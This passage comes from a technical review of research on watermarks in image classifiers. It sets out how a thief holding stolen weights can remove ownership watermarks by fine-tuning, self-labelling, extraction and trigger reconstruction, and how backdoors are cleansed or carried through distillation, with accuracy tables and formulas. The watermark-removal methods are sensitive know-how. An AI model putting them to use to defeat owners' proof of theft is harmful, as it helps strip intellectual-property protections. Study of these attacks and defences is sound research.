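| CIFAR-10 | Unrelated pictures | 93.63% | 90.48% | 87.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | Relabelled photographs | 93.49% | 93.05% | 93.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 93.31% | 91.60% | 85.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unrelated pictures | 73.37% | 65.98% | 66.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | Relabelled photographs | 74.95% | 71.78% | 73.41% |
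| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 73.14% | 69.92% | 68.64% |
| ImageNet32 | Unrelated pictures | 60.04% | – | 51.68% |
| ImageNet32 | Relabelled photographs | 58.31% | – | 52.76% |
| ImageNet32 | Adversarial | 59.60% | – | 50.22% |

On CIFAR-10, the claim holds for relabelled photographs, where the better copy is 0.3 points behind the original. On CIFAR-100, it holds for none of the four watermarks. Even with the better image collection for each watermark, the copies are behind the original by 1.5 points for relabelled photographs, 3.1 for stamped words, 3.2 for adversarial triggers and 6.6 for unrelated pictures.

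A thief might accept a larger loss. Under Lukas and colleagues' five-point limit, the attack without labels succeeds against three of the four watermarks on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet32 it fails against all four, because the copy of the stamped-word model also exceeds the limit, losing 5.9 points.

A few correct labels help a lot in the hardest cases. With a tenth of the ImageNet32 training images, or roughly 128 per class, the accuracy of the copy of the model with adversarial triggers rises from 50.22% to 53.52%, still six points below the original. Fine-tuning on those labels alone gives 50.27%, almost the same as using only the self-labelled images, so each kind of data adds something the other lacks.

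On ImageNet32, the model watermarked with stamped words was the most accurate original, and its copies were the most accurate copies. Chen and colleagues also suggest, based on the copies' accuracy, that stamped words may be easier to remove than the other watermarks. But copies of the relabelled-photograph model lose slightly less accuracy relative to their original than copies of the stamped-word model do, both when the thief has no labels (5.5 points compared with 5.9) and when the thief has a tenth of them and uses both methods (2.6 compared with 3.5).

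### The source of the images

Chen and colleagues conclude that the thief's choice of image collection matters little, which is true if the thief has some correct labels. When the thief has a fifth of the CIFAR training set, the copies made with STL-10 and ImageNet32 images differ by at most 0.4 points in the six CIFAR cases in the table above. Without correct labels, the difference reaches 5.9 points, for adversarial triggers on CIFAR-10.

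STL-10 gives much better results in two of the three CIFAR-10 cases, probably because it shares most of CIFAR-10's classes. On CIFAR-100, where it has no such advantage, each collection is better for two of the four watermarks.

Results were similar on a new task. When networks trained from scratch on the adapted model's labels, unlabelled STL-10 photographs always worked better than ImageNet32 images for classifying STL-10. The gap was much smaller when the thief started from the stolen weights, probably because those weights already contain most of the features the copy needs.

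Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, measured how much the source of the images matters when a copier starts from scratch. They copied two classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 photographs and one for digits in SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. For each classifier, they trained new networks on its soft labels, using at most 50,000 distinct images from each source.

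| Images used for copying | Copy of the CIFAR-10 model (original 95.5%) | Copy of the house-number model (original 96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | – |
| House numbers | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

CIFAR-100 worked well for copying the CIFAR-10 model even though the two datasets have different classes. Both are subsets of the same large collection of small web images. Images of house numbers worked much less well, and the copy learned nothing from noise.

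The noise result conflicts with the 69.2% that Frank and Davis got from noise, perhaps because they randomly altered and blended the images during training.

Copying with unrelated images can also work less well when the labels are unevenly spread across the classes. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2020) demonstrates this with a CIFAR-10 classifier, using random noise, computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, and house numbers as the images. It proposes balancing the labels, as Lee and colleagues did with web images, even if the images have nothing to do with their assigned classes.

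A thief with the weights can do this cheaply by labelling a million pictures and keeping a balanced selection. REFIT makes no such selection, so its results may understate what a careful thief could achieve with ImageNet32. On the other hand, both of its collections consist of varied photographs of everyday things. Chen and colleagues did not test anything as remote as house numbers, so it is unclear whether stolen weights would protect a thief who had only images like that. (Later researchers disputed how easily a thief could find suitable images.)

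### How many images

Chen and colleagues varied the number of STL-10 photographs used on CIFAR-100 with the stamped-word watermark, running each setting four times. Adding 5,000 photographs improved accuracy considerably, and accuracy kept rising as they added more.

ImageNet32 has almost 13 times as many images as STL-10, but the thief may not use them all. If the thief trains on 50 self-labelled images for every 100 correctly labelled ones, 20 passes through 10,000 correctly labelled images would use 100,000 self-labelled ones. That is enough to cover all of STL-10 but only about 8% of ImageNet32.

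When a copier starts from scratch, the number of images needed depends heavily on their quality. Truong and colleagues trained a second network to generate images on which the copy and the original disagreed. Their copy of the CIFAR-10 model reached 88.1% accuracy after 20 million queries. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports a copy that reached 88.8% after only 5,000 queries, where the original was 93.9% accurate. With the same 5,000 queries, five earlier methods based on image generators reached between 10.7% and 13.4%, hardly better than guessing.

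At the prices Orekondy and colleagues found, 20 million queries would cost \$20,000 to \$40,000, and 5,000 would cost \$5 to \$10. A thief who has the model's weights pays only for computing, so the number of images mostly affects how long it takes to collect them and train on them.

### Hard or soft labels

Chen and colleagues compared soft and hard labels on CIFAR-10 and got 91.6% with soft labels and 91.93% with hard ones. But their main results give 92.41% for what appears to be the same hard-label experiment. This half-point discrepancy is larger than the difference between soft and hard labels, so we can't tell from the comparison which is better. The results do suggest that any advantage of soft labels in this setting is small.

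For copies trained from scratch, soft labels are clearly better. With *CaBaGe* (2024), an extraction method that uses several image generators and balances the classes they produce, the copy agreed with the original on CIFAR-10 97.3% of the time when trained on soft labels and 91.0% when trained on hard ones. The gap was much wider on CIFAR-100, where agreement was 89.6% with soft labels and 70.5% with hard ones. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* also finds that soft labels improve both its own method and the earlier ones.

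The starting weights probably explain the contrast. A network with random weights has to learn which classes resemble each other, and soft labels contain that information for every image. The stolen weights already encode it, so hard labels only need to preserve the original model's top prediction while the high learning rate disrupts the rest of the network.

The REFIT comparison was also an easy test for hard labels. It used ten classes and 10,000 correct labels, so the self-labelled images could add little. A thief with no correct labels and a hundred classes might well benefit from soft labels, but the published comparison doesn't cover that case.

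### Harder tasks and weaker classes

Self-labelled images generally help more on harder tasks. With a fifth of the correct labels and the same three watermarks as in the table above, the better of the two image collections added 0.2 to 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 to 4.5 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet32 the gain was 2.5 to 3.1 points.

Elastic weight consolidation also helped more on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet32 than on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because those two datasets have fewer training images per class, which could also explain the pattern for self-labelling. A fifth of the training set contains 1,000 images per class for CIFAR-10 but only 100 for CIFAR-100. ImageNet32 has about 256, yet its gains are at least as steady as those on CIFAR-100. The number of classes probably matters as well, because 500 classes are difficult to tell apart in 32 by 32 pixel images even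 with more examples of each.

Task difficulty has an even larger effect on copying from scratch. CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles were enough to copy a house-number digit reader almost perfectly, and random noise produced a copy that was 84.1% accurate. Truong and colleagues suggest that reading digits requires simpler features, which a network can learn from almost any input. When they used house-number images from only five of the ten classes, the copy was still 96.1% accurate. Success on digits is therefore little evidence of how well an attack would work on a harder task.

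Average accuracy can hide damage to individual classes. Chen and colleagues looked at the classes on which the copies did worst and found that self-labelled images improved accuracy on them significantly. This matters to a thief who wants to sell the model, since customers would notice if it had almost stopped recognising one kind of object. The self-labelled images may help because many of them resemble the weak classes in some way, even if few show a member of those classes.

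### Moving the stolen model to a new task

STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, so a thief who wants to classify its images has good reason to start from someone else's model. The stolen model had also not been trained on these images, which makes this test more realistic than the CIFAR experiments.

When the stolen model had been trained on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning it at a high learning rate removed the watermark and left the copy at least as accurate on STL-10 as the watermarked model after ordinary adaptation to that task. Adding either self-labelled images or elastic weight consolidation made the copy more accurate than the adapted watermarked model.

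Stolen models trained on ImageNet32 were about ten points more accurate on STL-10, even though ImageNet32's classes match STL-10's less closely. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of images in ImageNet32. But fine-tuning alone now lowered this higher accuracy. Adding self-labelled STL-10 photographs restored it to about that of the watermarked model, and adding elastic weight consolidation as well gave the best results.

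To check for the watermark after the change of task, Chen and colleagues put the original last layer back on the copy, as Adi and colleagues had done. An owner who can only query the thief's service could not do that.

### Choosing the settings without the triggers

Chen and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each dataset and watermark, and they could measure both watermark accuracy and test accuracy while tuning. A thief can't measure watermark accuracy and usually doesn't know what kind of watermark the model carries, so the accuracies above are closer to the best a thief could achieve than to what a typical thief would get.

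On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the recommended starting learning rate of 0.05 is within or close to the best range for every watermark. But when a thief transfers an ImageNet32 model with adversarial triggers to STL-10, the best rates are between 0.003 and 0.008, so 0.05 would be at least six times too high. Starting there would probably remove the watermark but also reduce accuracy more than a rate in the best range would.

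The network architecture also affects how much accuracy is lost when a watermark is removed, although Chen and colleagues say it has no critical influence on embedding or removing one. When they fine-tuned VGG-16, an older design, on a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training set to remove unrelated-picture triggers, its accuracy fell by 9.4 points, from 72.19% to 62.80%. ResNet-18 lost 6.7 points in the same comparison. VGG-16 therefore had more accuracy to recover, but these figures are for fine-tuning without self-labelled images, so they don't measure how much the images would restore.

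All three of the owners' tasks used 32-by-32-pixel images. At that size, photographs from different collections look more alike than at full resolution, where differences in cameras, framing and fine texture are visible. The borrowed images may therefore have been more useful than they would be against a commercial classifier that uses larger images.

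## 2020 to 2026: rival methods, and whether the watermark is really gone

REFIT works only if the thief can find suitable images to label. In *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) objected that a thief would struggle to collect many unlabelled images like the owner's training data, and that images from other sources could make the model less accurate at its task.

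### Doing without borrowed images

The WILD method needs only a small, correctly labelled share of the training set. It makes ten damaged versions of each image by filling random rectangles with noise, then fine-tunes the watermarked model to classify them correctly. The owner's watermark is a logo or noise pattern that covers part of an ordinary picture, so a model trained to classify images correctly despite covered patches should do the same despite the watermark.

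Liu and colleagues found that this wasn't enough on its own. They therefore added a penalty that makes the network represent damaged and intact images alike:

$$L=L_{\text{damaged}}+\beta\,D\big(G(x),\,G(x')\big),$$

where $x$ is an intact image, $x'$ is its damaged version, $G$ is the output of the last convolutional layer, $D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

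The table shows CIFAR-10 results when the thief has a fifth of the training set. The last column is for REFIT's fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation, at the highest learning rate Liu and colleagues tried.

| Triggers | Original accuracy | WILD: accuracy / watermark accuracy | Fine-tuning: accuracy / watermark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the corner | 91.3% | 89.8% / 8.0% | 87.0% / 3.8% |
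| Added noise | 90.6% | 90.5% / 1.4% | 87.8% / 1.9% |
| Unrelated pictures | 91.7% | 88.9% / 16% | 87.5% / 22% |

WILD clearly preserves more accuracy here. It is less convincing against unrelated pictures, which don't cover anything. Between 14% and 17% of that watermark remained, depending on the measure used for $D$, and Lukas and colleagues later found a threshold of 14.9% for unrelated pictures on CIFAR-10. With only a tenth of the training set, two of the three versions of WILD also failed against the corner pattern, leaving watermark accuracies of 48% and 97%.

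The comparison doesn't test the objection, because Liu and colleagues ran REFIT without any self-labelled images. Their highest learning rate was also a tenth of the 0.05 that Chen and colleagues recommend. The two rates may not be comparable, though, because the optimiser in these tests rescales the step for each weight.

The objection is partly right. Images suited to the task are hard to come by, and the 2019 attacks avoided the problem by taking theirs from the benchmark. But REFIT's images came from other collections, and they improved the copy's accuracy when the thief had few correct labels. The harm that Liu and colleagues predicted is more likely when the available images look nothing like the task's own. WILD also needs correctly labelled images, which are what a thief is most likely to lack, and even a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is 5,000 of them.

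### Cleaning a suspect model without labels

Someone who downloads a model from an untrusted source may have the same goal as the thief who wants to remove a watermark. The model may contain a malicious backdoor that, for example, makes it give the attacker's chosen label to any picture with a small checkerboard added. The user wants to remove the backdoor and keep the model's accuracy, but has no labelled images and doesn't know what the trigger looks like.

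*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) starts with a copy of the suspect model and replaces some of its weights with random ones. In a ResNet-18, it replaces 1% of the weights in the first layer and in each of the first two blocks. The share is 3% in the next two blocks, 9% in the two after that, 27% in the last two, and 10% in the final layer. The later blocks contain most of the weights, so about a fifth of all the weights become random.

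They then train this damaged copy to reproduce the suspect model's soft labels on unlabelled images. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}=H(p,q)-H(p,p),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the suspect model's and the copy's probabilities at the same temperature. The last term doesn't depend on the copy, so this is ordinary distillation.

Without the random weights, the copy would start with $q=p$ and have almost nothing to learn. The random weights introduce errors, and training corrects them using clean images, which don't trigger the backdoor. In REFIT, a high learning rate probably has the same effect by pushing the weights away from their original values. This method lies between fine-tuning, which replaces none of the weights at the start, and training from scratch, which replaces all of them.

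The scheme above, which puts most of the random weights in the later layers, gave 91.6% accuracy. Spreading them evenly gave almost the same accuracy, 91.4%, but putting most of them in the early layers reduced it to 86.3%.

The next table shows how the source of the images affected the results on CIFAR-10. The figures are averages over six kinds of backdoor, with fourteen models for each. Backdoor success is the share of triggered pictures that receive the attacker's label.

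| Unlabelled images | Accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| None (the suspect model) | 92.7% | 97.2% |
| 2,500 from CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 3.7% |
| 2,500 from Tiny-ImageNet | 91.1% | 15.3% |
| 20,000 from ImageNet, in 1,000 classes | 92.0% | 9.7% |
| 2,500 traffic signs | 82.6% | 18.0% |

The CIFAR-10 images came from the official test set, so the suspect model had not trained on them. Ordinary fine-tuning on 2,500 correctly labelled images left an average backdoor success rate of 21.3%, mostly because it barely weakened one of the six backdoors.

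Borrowed photographs preserved accuracy well, as in REFIT, but removed the backdoors less reliably. A backdoor made of faint noise still worked 61.8% of the time with Tiny-ImageNet pictures, and one that slightly warps the picture worked 83.9% of the time with traffic signs. The workshop paper *Removing Backdoor Behaviors with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) suggests that images of the task may not be needed at all, which is too optimistic for a user who needs every backdoor gone.

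For three of the subtler backdoors, adding more web images made removal less effective. Pang and colleagues suspect that some of these images contain light noise resembling the triggers. The backdoored model's labels for those images would then pass part of the backdoor to the copy. When the researchers kept the total at 2,000 images, spreading these over more classes tended to lower the backdoor's success rate while leaving accuracy about the same.

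Soft labels raised accuracy by about one point with CIFAR-10 images and by more than two with Tiny-ImageNet images. Frank and Davis found the same pattern for students trained from scratch, but Chen and colleagues saw little difference when they fine-tuned stolen weights with some correct labels.

A thief can also use this method to remove a watermark. The thief's task is easier than that of a user removing a backdoor, because the thief only has to get the watermark accuracy below the owner's threshold. An accuracy of 10% is usually low enough, while a backdoor that works one time in ten is still dangerous.

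### How extraction compares with changing the stolen weights

Lukas and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, covering eleven watermarking schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Extraction was the most effective kind of attack. Training a new network from scratch on the watermarked model's soft labels defeated eight or nine of the eleven schemes on each dataset (the paper's text and table disagree about one of them). Starting from a public pretrained network defeated at least ten on CIFAR-10 and nine on ImageNet. Combining that attack with label smoothing, which makes the training labels less confident, defeated all eleven on both datasets.

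With the best attack on each scheme, the thief's copy lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and at most two on ImageNet, except against entangled watermarks (described in a later section), where it lost three. On CIFAR-10, the thief needed about 20,000 unlabelled images to train a good enough copy from scratch, or about 5,000 when starting from a pretrained network. On ImageNet, both approaches needed at least 500,000. Computing cost about \$43 to train an ImageNet model from scratch and \$10 to adapt a pretrained one.

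The data behind these extraction results favoured the thief. Lukas and colleagues gave the owner and the extracting thief the same training set, so the watermarked model had already learned the right answer to most of the thief's queries. Attackers who modified the stolen weights had only a third of the data, none of which the owner had used.

When the thief instead trained from scratch on pictures from OpenImages, the attack failed. For CIFAR-10, almost all the watermarks survived, and for ImageNet, the copies were too inaccurate to be useful. Lukas and colleagues conclude that having images from the original task is crucial.

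This supports the objection to borrowed images better than anything in the WILD experiments, but it concerns a thief who starts without the model's weights. It is surprising that the watermarks survived, since Shafieinejad and colleagues had argued that ordinary queries never reach the triggers. A large collection of web photographs may contain enough pictures resembling the triggers to reveal some of the secret answers, as Pang and colleagues suspect happened with their backdoors.

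Attacks on the stolen weights varied more. Together they defeated every scheme on CIFAR-10 and all but one on ImageNet, but individual attacks often worked against only some schemes. For example, the weight-penalty attack from 2019 defeated five of the eleven schemes on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet.

Training an intact model on its own predictions produces zero gradients, so Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned intact models on true labels and used predicted labels only after randomising the last layer.

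### With a thousand images, or none

A thief who has the model's weights can still remove most watermarks with much less data. In *Neural Dehydration*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) used the stolen model to reconstruct images that resemble its triggers, then fine-tuned the model to stop giving the secret answers to them. They tested ten schemes and counted one as defeated if the watermark fell below its threshold and the copy kept at least 90% of the original accuracy.

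Under this rule, a CIFAR-10 model that is 94% accurate can lose up to 9.4 percentage points of accuracy. The table also shows the same results under the stricter five-point limit of Lukas and colleagues.

| The thief's images | Schemes defeated | Accuracy lost (points) | Defeated with at most five points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from CIFAR-10, correctly labelled | 10 of 10 | 0.7 to 7.9 | 8 |
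| 2,000 from CIFAR-100, unlabelled | 9 of 10 | 1.0 to 9.4 | 6 |
| None | 5 of 5 | 3.3 to 5.5 | 4 |

The attack without images works only on schemes that give all triggers the same label, so Lu and colleagues tested it on five such schemes. In the middle row, the fine-tuning data include CIFAR-100 pictures with stand-in labels, which help keep the model accurate while it unlearns the reconstructed triggers.

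Only the scheme of Adi and colleagues, which uses abstract pictures, survived in the middle row. Lu and colleagues think outside photographs are more likely to activate the parts of the network that respond to such pictures. If so, training on those photographs would help preserve the watermark. Anyone who labels borrowed images runs this risk, although REFIT did bring unrelated-picture watermarks below the threshold.

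Fine-tuning at a high learning rate with the same 1,000 labelled images met both of Lu and colleagues' conditions for only two of the ten schemes. For the other eight, it either left the watermark in place or reduced accuracy too much.

Extraction did even worse with so little data. Lu and colleagues copied models with three different watermarks from scratch, and the copies were under 50% accurate with 1,000 images and 82% to 87% accurate with a third of the training set. They also tested the pretrained-network attack that Lukas and colleagues had combined with label smoothing. It reached only about 66% with 5,000 images, although Lukas and colleagues had found that many enough for a successful attack. The two groups may have used quite different pretrained networks, and how much data a thief needs probably depends heavily on that choice.

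The extracted copies also gave erratic results for the noise-based watermark. It was below the threshold with 2% and 10% of the training data but well above it with 5% and 33%. Since all its triggers have the same label, this variation seems more likely to be due to chance than to the amount of data.

*SEW* is designed to stop attackers from reconstructing triggers. The owner adds noise to the secret pattern and trains the model to give the correct label to pictures carrying these near-copies. Only an almost exact pattern then produces the secret answer, so an attacker has far fewer working patterns to find. On CIFAR-10, watermark accuracy stayed at about 98% against three attacks that reconstruct triggers, including the attack by Lu and colleagues, which pushed watermark accuracy below 15% for seven of ten older schemes.

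The *SEW* tests leave out extraction, on the grounds that a thief with so many images would more likely train their own model. Like Guo and Potkonjak's similar argument, this reasoning leaves out the cost of labels. The omission is also serious for this design because a watermark that responds only to an almost exact pattern should affect ordinary answers very little, so a copy trained on those answers would probably lose it.

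Fine-tuning removed the *SEW* watermark only at learning rates that also reduced accuracy unacceptably. Self-labelled images repair this kind of damage in REFIT, but the *SEW* test didn't include them. Neither did the fine-tuning tests by Liu, Lukas, Lu and their colleagues. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about fine-tuning alone than about fine-tuning with self-labelled images.

### What a low score leaves open

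In all these studies, "removed" means only that watermark accuracy is below the threshold. A copy can score that low and still carry part of the watermark.

The abstract-picture watermark, for example, scored 49.3 after Lu and colleagues' attack with 1,000 labelled images, on a scale where 50 is the threshold. If the threshold is a watermark accuracy of 15%, as Lukas and colleagues found, this score corresponds to an accuracy of about 14%. In the *SEW* tests, the same attack on the same scheme left an accuracy of 14.7%.

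With 100 triggers and random labels among ten classes, an unrelated model makes 14 or more matches about one time in eight, so the owner can't accuse anyone. But suppose the owner had planted 2,000 triggers and the copy still matched 14% of them. That is 280 matches where chance predicts 200, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2000\times0.1\times0.9}\approx13.4.$$

The excess is six standard deviations, which is overwhelming evidence. The watermark in the copy would be no stronger than before, but the owner would have a more sensitive test.

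Even a score at chance level measures only the model's current answers. The model's weights may still be close to values that would produce the secret answers.

### Bringing a watermark back

Ngo and colleagues showed that this can happen when they revived watermarks after low-rate fine-tuning by retraining on the owner's original images. They set aside some of the CIFAR-10 training images to make triggers, 200 for each watermark, and split the rest into 70% for the owner and 30% for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned for 50 rounds and then retrained on the owner's images for 30. They tested five watermarking schemes on ResNet-18 and three of those on a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a set of patches.

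Watermarks came back on both networks, most clearly those made of unrelated pictures, here photographs of house numbers. On ResNet-18, watermark accuracy for these pictures rose again even after fine-tuning at the two higher learning rates, 0.0005 and 0.001, though it then swung between high and low values. Watermarks made of text laid over ordinary pictures sometimes weakened further during retraining.

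Their explanation is that the owner's training took the weights to a low point in the loss for ordinary images and triggers together. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate moves the weights up the side of the valley around that point. Training on the original images then brings them back to the bottom, where the network also gives the secret answers. If fine-tuning has carried the weights over a ridge, the same training takes them to a different low point, where the network may not give those answers.

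Plots of the training path support this, since the path usually turns sharply during retraining and heads towards lower loss on the triggers. But the plots reduce millions of weights to two dimensions, and Ngo and colleagues note that the earlier points on the path are inaccurate. The recovery itself is stronger evidence, because no trigger appeared in the retraining data, so the information needed to restore the secret answers must have survived in the weights.

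An owner could use this as a second test, because retraining on the original images shouldn't raise the watermark accuracy of an unmarked model. But the suspect model would have to be retrained, so the owner would need either a service that lets customers fine-tune it or a neutral party with access to its weights.

Including the original images in the fine-tuning data can also slow the loss of a watermark. When Ngo and colleagues did this, watermarks that used noise or unrelated pictures as triggers lasted longer on ResNet-18, but not on the transformer. In the REFIT experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the thief's labelled images all came from the owner's training set. This may have made those watermarks harder to remove than for a thief with new photographs.

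### Why a copy trained from scratch may differ

Ngo and colleagues also trained new networks from scratch on the watermarked models' hard labels, then retrained these copies on the original images with correct labels. The retraining didn't increase watermark accuracy. A new network starts from different random weights and reaches a different low-loss region, so it has no earlier watermarked state for retraining to restore. Low watermark accuracy is therefore better evidence of erasure in such a copy than in a fine-tuned model.

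But the scores weren't always low. The table gives the range of watermark accuracy across the schemes tested, measured on the copies before retraining. It leaves out entangled watermarks, which are meant to survive extraction.

| Triggers, all labelled "airplane" | ResNet-18 copies | Vision transformer copies |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 0% | 4.5% to 47% |
| Text laid over the picture | 1.5% to 6.5% | 3% to 7.5% |
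| House numbers | 18% to 42% | 27.5% to 96.5% |
| Adversarial | 12.5% to 26% | 26.5% to 73.5% |

A copy trained only on hard labels had a watermark accuracy of 96.5%, which seems to contradict the 2019 finding that such copies lose the watermark. But all the triggers had the same label, and the table doesn't show how often unmarked networks label house numbers as airplanes.

The transformers were also less accurate than the ResNets, scoring 75% to 80% on test images compared with 85% to 88%. If they made more mistakes on the copier's images too, their labels could have carried more of the watermark, as Shafieinejad and colleagues found with half-trained originals. Random trigger labels and a set of unmarked transformers would help distinguish the two explanations.

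Copies made with REFIT or with the method of Pang and colleagues are harder to judge. REFIT's high learning rate may move the weights out of the original valley, but accuracy on ordinary images can't confirm that it has. The method of Pang and colleagues leaves about four fifths of the weights at their original values when training starts, and distillation then pulls the network's answers on ordinary images back towards the suspect model's. Ngo and colleagues didn't try to restore a watermark in either kind of copy.

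## 2021 to 2026: watermarks designed to pass into the copy

A copy trained from scratch can learn a watermark only if the labels on the copier's own images reveal it. From 2021, designers therefore built watermarks that affect how a model handles ordinary images, so that the copy learns the watermark along with the task. These watermarks survived most of their designers' extraction tests, though some work only if the copier trains on the model's full probabilities.

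### Which hidden behaviours reach a student

In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (October 2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues tested what a student model learns from clean ImageNet images. They trained ResNet-50 teachers to respond with a secret label to four well-known kinds of artificial trigger: a small patch, a second picture blended over the first, a fake reflection and a slight warp. The teachers gave the secret label to between 97.7% and 99.98% of triggered images. The researchers then distilled each teacher into a ResNet-18 using only untouched images. The students gave the secret label to at most 0.8% of triggered images.

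They compared these triggers with a hidden rule that a small share of ordinary images already satisfy. The teacher gives the secret label to those images too, so a student sees the behaviour during distillation without any altered images. At test time, the researchers changed other images to fit the rule. With two versions of the rule, the ResNet-18 students gave the secret label to 96.2% and 96.7% of these images, and students half as wide did so for 94.8% and 99.0%. These students had also learned partly from true labels, which contradict the rule.

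If 3% of a thief's 100,000 pictures happen to satisfy such a rule, about 3,000 of the labels will show it. The same collection may contain no pictures with the owner's patch in the right corner.

Lee and colleagues also looked at which parts of the teachers produced the secret answer. With the artificial triggers, these parts contributed little when the teacher classified ordinary images, whereas with the hidden rule they contributed about as much as other parts of the network. This supports the 2019 hypothesis that a watermarked network handles its triggers as outliers, separately from the task.

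The hidden rule also survived distillation on other images. When students were trained on photographs from COCO, both versions worked on every test image. When students were trained on computer-drawn pictures, the two versions worked on 94.8% and 100% of test images, even though these students were too inaccurate to use, classifying only about 15% of ordinary images correctly.

When the distillation images came from only 50 ImageNet classes, the rule worked on 94.7% and 99.96% of test images if the secret label's class was among the 50, and on none if it wasn't. Lee and colleagues conclude that without that class, the images no longer showed the rule. But a student model that has seen no examples of a class is unlikely to predict it, which may also have contributed to the drop to zero.

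A varied collection of public images best preserves a model's accuracy in the copy, but it is also more likely to bring out a hidden behaviour. This may have happened when Lukas and colleagues used web photographs to copy CIFAR-10 models.

The rule made the owner's ResNet-50 teachers 2.1 and 3.6 points less accurate than an unmarked one, because they mislabelled ordinary images that satisfied the rule.

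### Entangled watermarks

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, tried to make the triggers share features with the task without mislabelling ordinary images. They begin with a network small enough to show how copying loses a watermark. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer "yes" if they add up to more than 1. The owner also wants it to answer "yes" whenever the second number is −1, which never happens in ordinary use. This network does both:

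$$\sigma\big(R(x_1)+2R(x_2)-R(x_2+2)+1\big),$$

where $R$ replaces negative numbers with zero and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns the result into a probability of "yes". Jia and colleagues trained a copy on the network's answers to ordinary inputs and got

$$\sigma\big(0.96R(x_1)+1.08R(x_2)-1\big).$$

| Inputs | Owner's network | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 57%, yes | 59%, yes |
| 0.5 and 0.2 | 43%, no | 42%, no |
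| 0.5 and −1 (trigger) | 62%, yes | 37%, no |

The copy is nearly perfect on ordinary inputs but has lost the watermark. In the owner's network, the neuron $R(x_2+2)$ helps with both ordinary inputs and the trigger. The copy didn't need to keep the watermark, because other weights give the same answers on ordinary inputs.

Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to represent triggers and ordinary images alike in several of its layers. For handwritten digits, the triggers could be pictures of a 1 with a small white square added, all labelled "7". The owner wants the network's internal response to these pictures to resemble its response to real 7s. To measure the resemblance, Jia and colleagues use the soft nearest neighbour loss,

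$$S=-\frac1N\sum_i \ln\frac{\sum_{j\ne i,\;g_j=g_i}e^{-\|a_i-a_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-\|a_i-a_k\|^2/T}},$$

where $a_i$ is a layer's output for picture $i$, $g_i$ records whether the picture is a trigger or a real 7, and $T$ sets how quickly the influence of a neighbour fades with distance. The fraction is the share of a picture's nearby neighbours that belong to its own group.

Suppose a trigger has one other trigger nearby, with a weight of 0.8, and one real 7 further away, with a weight of 0.1. The fraction is then 0.8/0.9, and the trigger adds about 0.12 to the average. If the real 7 moves as close as the other trigger, the fraction falls to one half and the contribution rises to 0.69. A high $S$ therefore means that the two groups overlap. The owner minimises

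$$L=L_{\text{task}}-\kappa\sum_l S_l,$$

where $l$ runs over the chosen layers. The minus sign makes training increase the overlap, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly.

Jia and colleagues tested the watermark by having each model label its own training images, then training a new network of the same architecture on the labelled images. The table shows watermark accuracy minus the share of triggers that an unmarked model assigns the secret label.

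| Task | Ordinary watermark: owner | Ordinary watermark: copy | Entangled watermark: owner | Entangled watermark: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100.0% | 0.3% | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| Clothing | 98.8% | 9.0% | 87.8% | 58.1% |
| Clothing, ResNet | 75.6% | 5.7% | 94.2% | 24.6% |
| Spoken words | 98.7% | 3.6% | 96.5% | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.9% | 7.8% | 25.7% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.4% | 8.3% | 67.9% | 21.6% |

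On average, copies kept 38.4% of the entangled watermark and 5.8% of the ordinary one. Entangling lowered the accuracy of the owner's model by 0.8 points on average and by about three at most.

Copies varied widely around these averages. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 12.3 points, so some copies probably carried almost no watermark. Even the owner's CIFAR-10 model gave the secret label to few of the triggers. Jia and colleagues suggest that deep residual networks such as ResNet-18 make entangling harder because triggers share few features with the ordinary images.

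"Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction" calculates that an owner could prove theft with 95% confidence using fewer than 100 queries. At that confidence level, an owner would falsely accuse one in 20 innocent models tested. Lukas and colleagues later removed entangled watermarks.

### MEA-Defender: triggers made from ordinary images

*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) builds its triggers entirely from pictures that belong to the task. The owner might crop a picture of a car, paste it onto a picture of an airplane in a fixed arrangement and label the result "bird". Customers are unlikely to send such a combined picture, but any collection that covers the task contains cars and airplanes.

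The owner trains the model to call these composites birds while keeping its outputs for them close to its outputs for cars and airplanes. These two aims conflict, so an algorithm adjusts how much each one counts during training. Adding the closeness requirement raised the share of triggers matched from 80.8% to 100% for the owner's model and from 27.0% to 76.2% for the copy.

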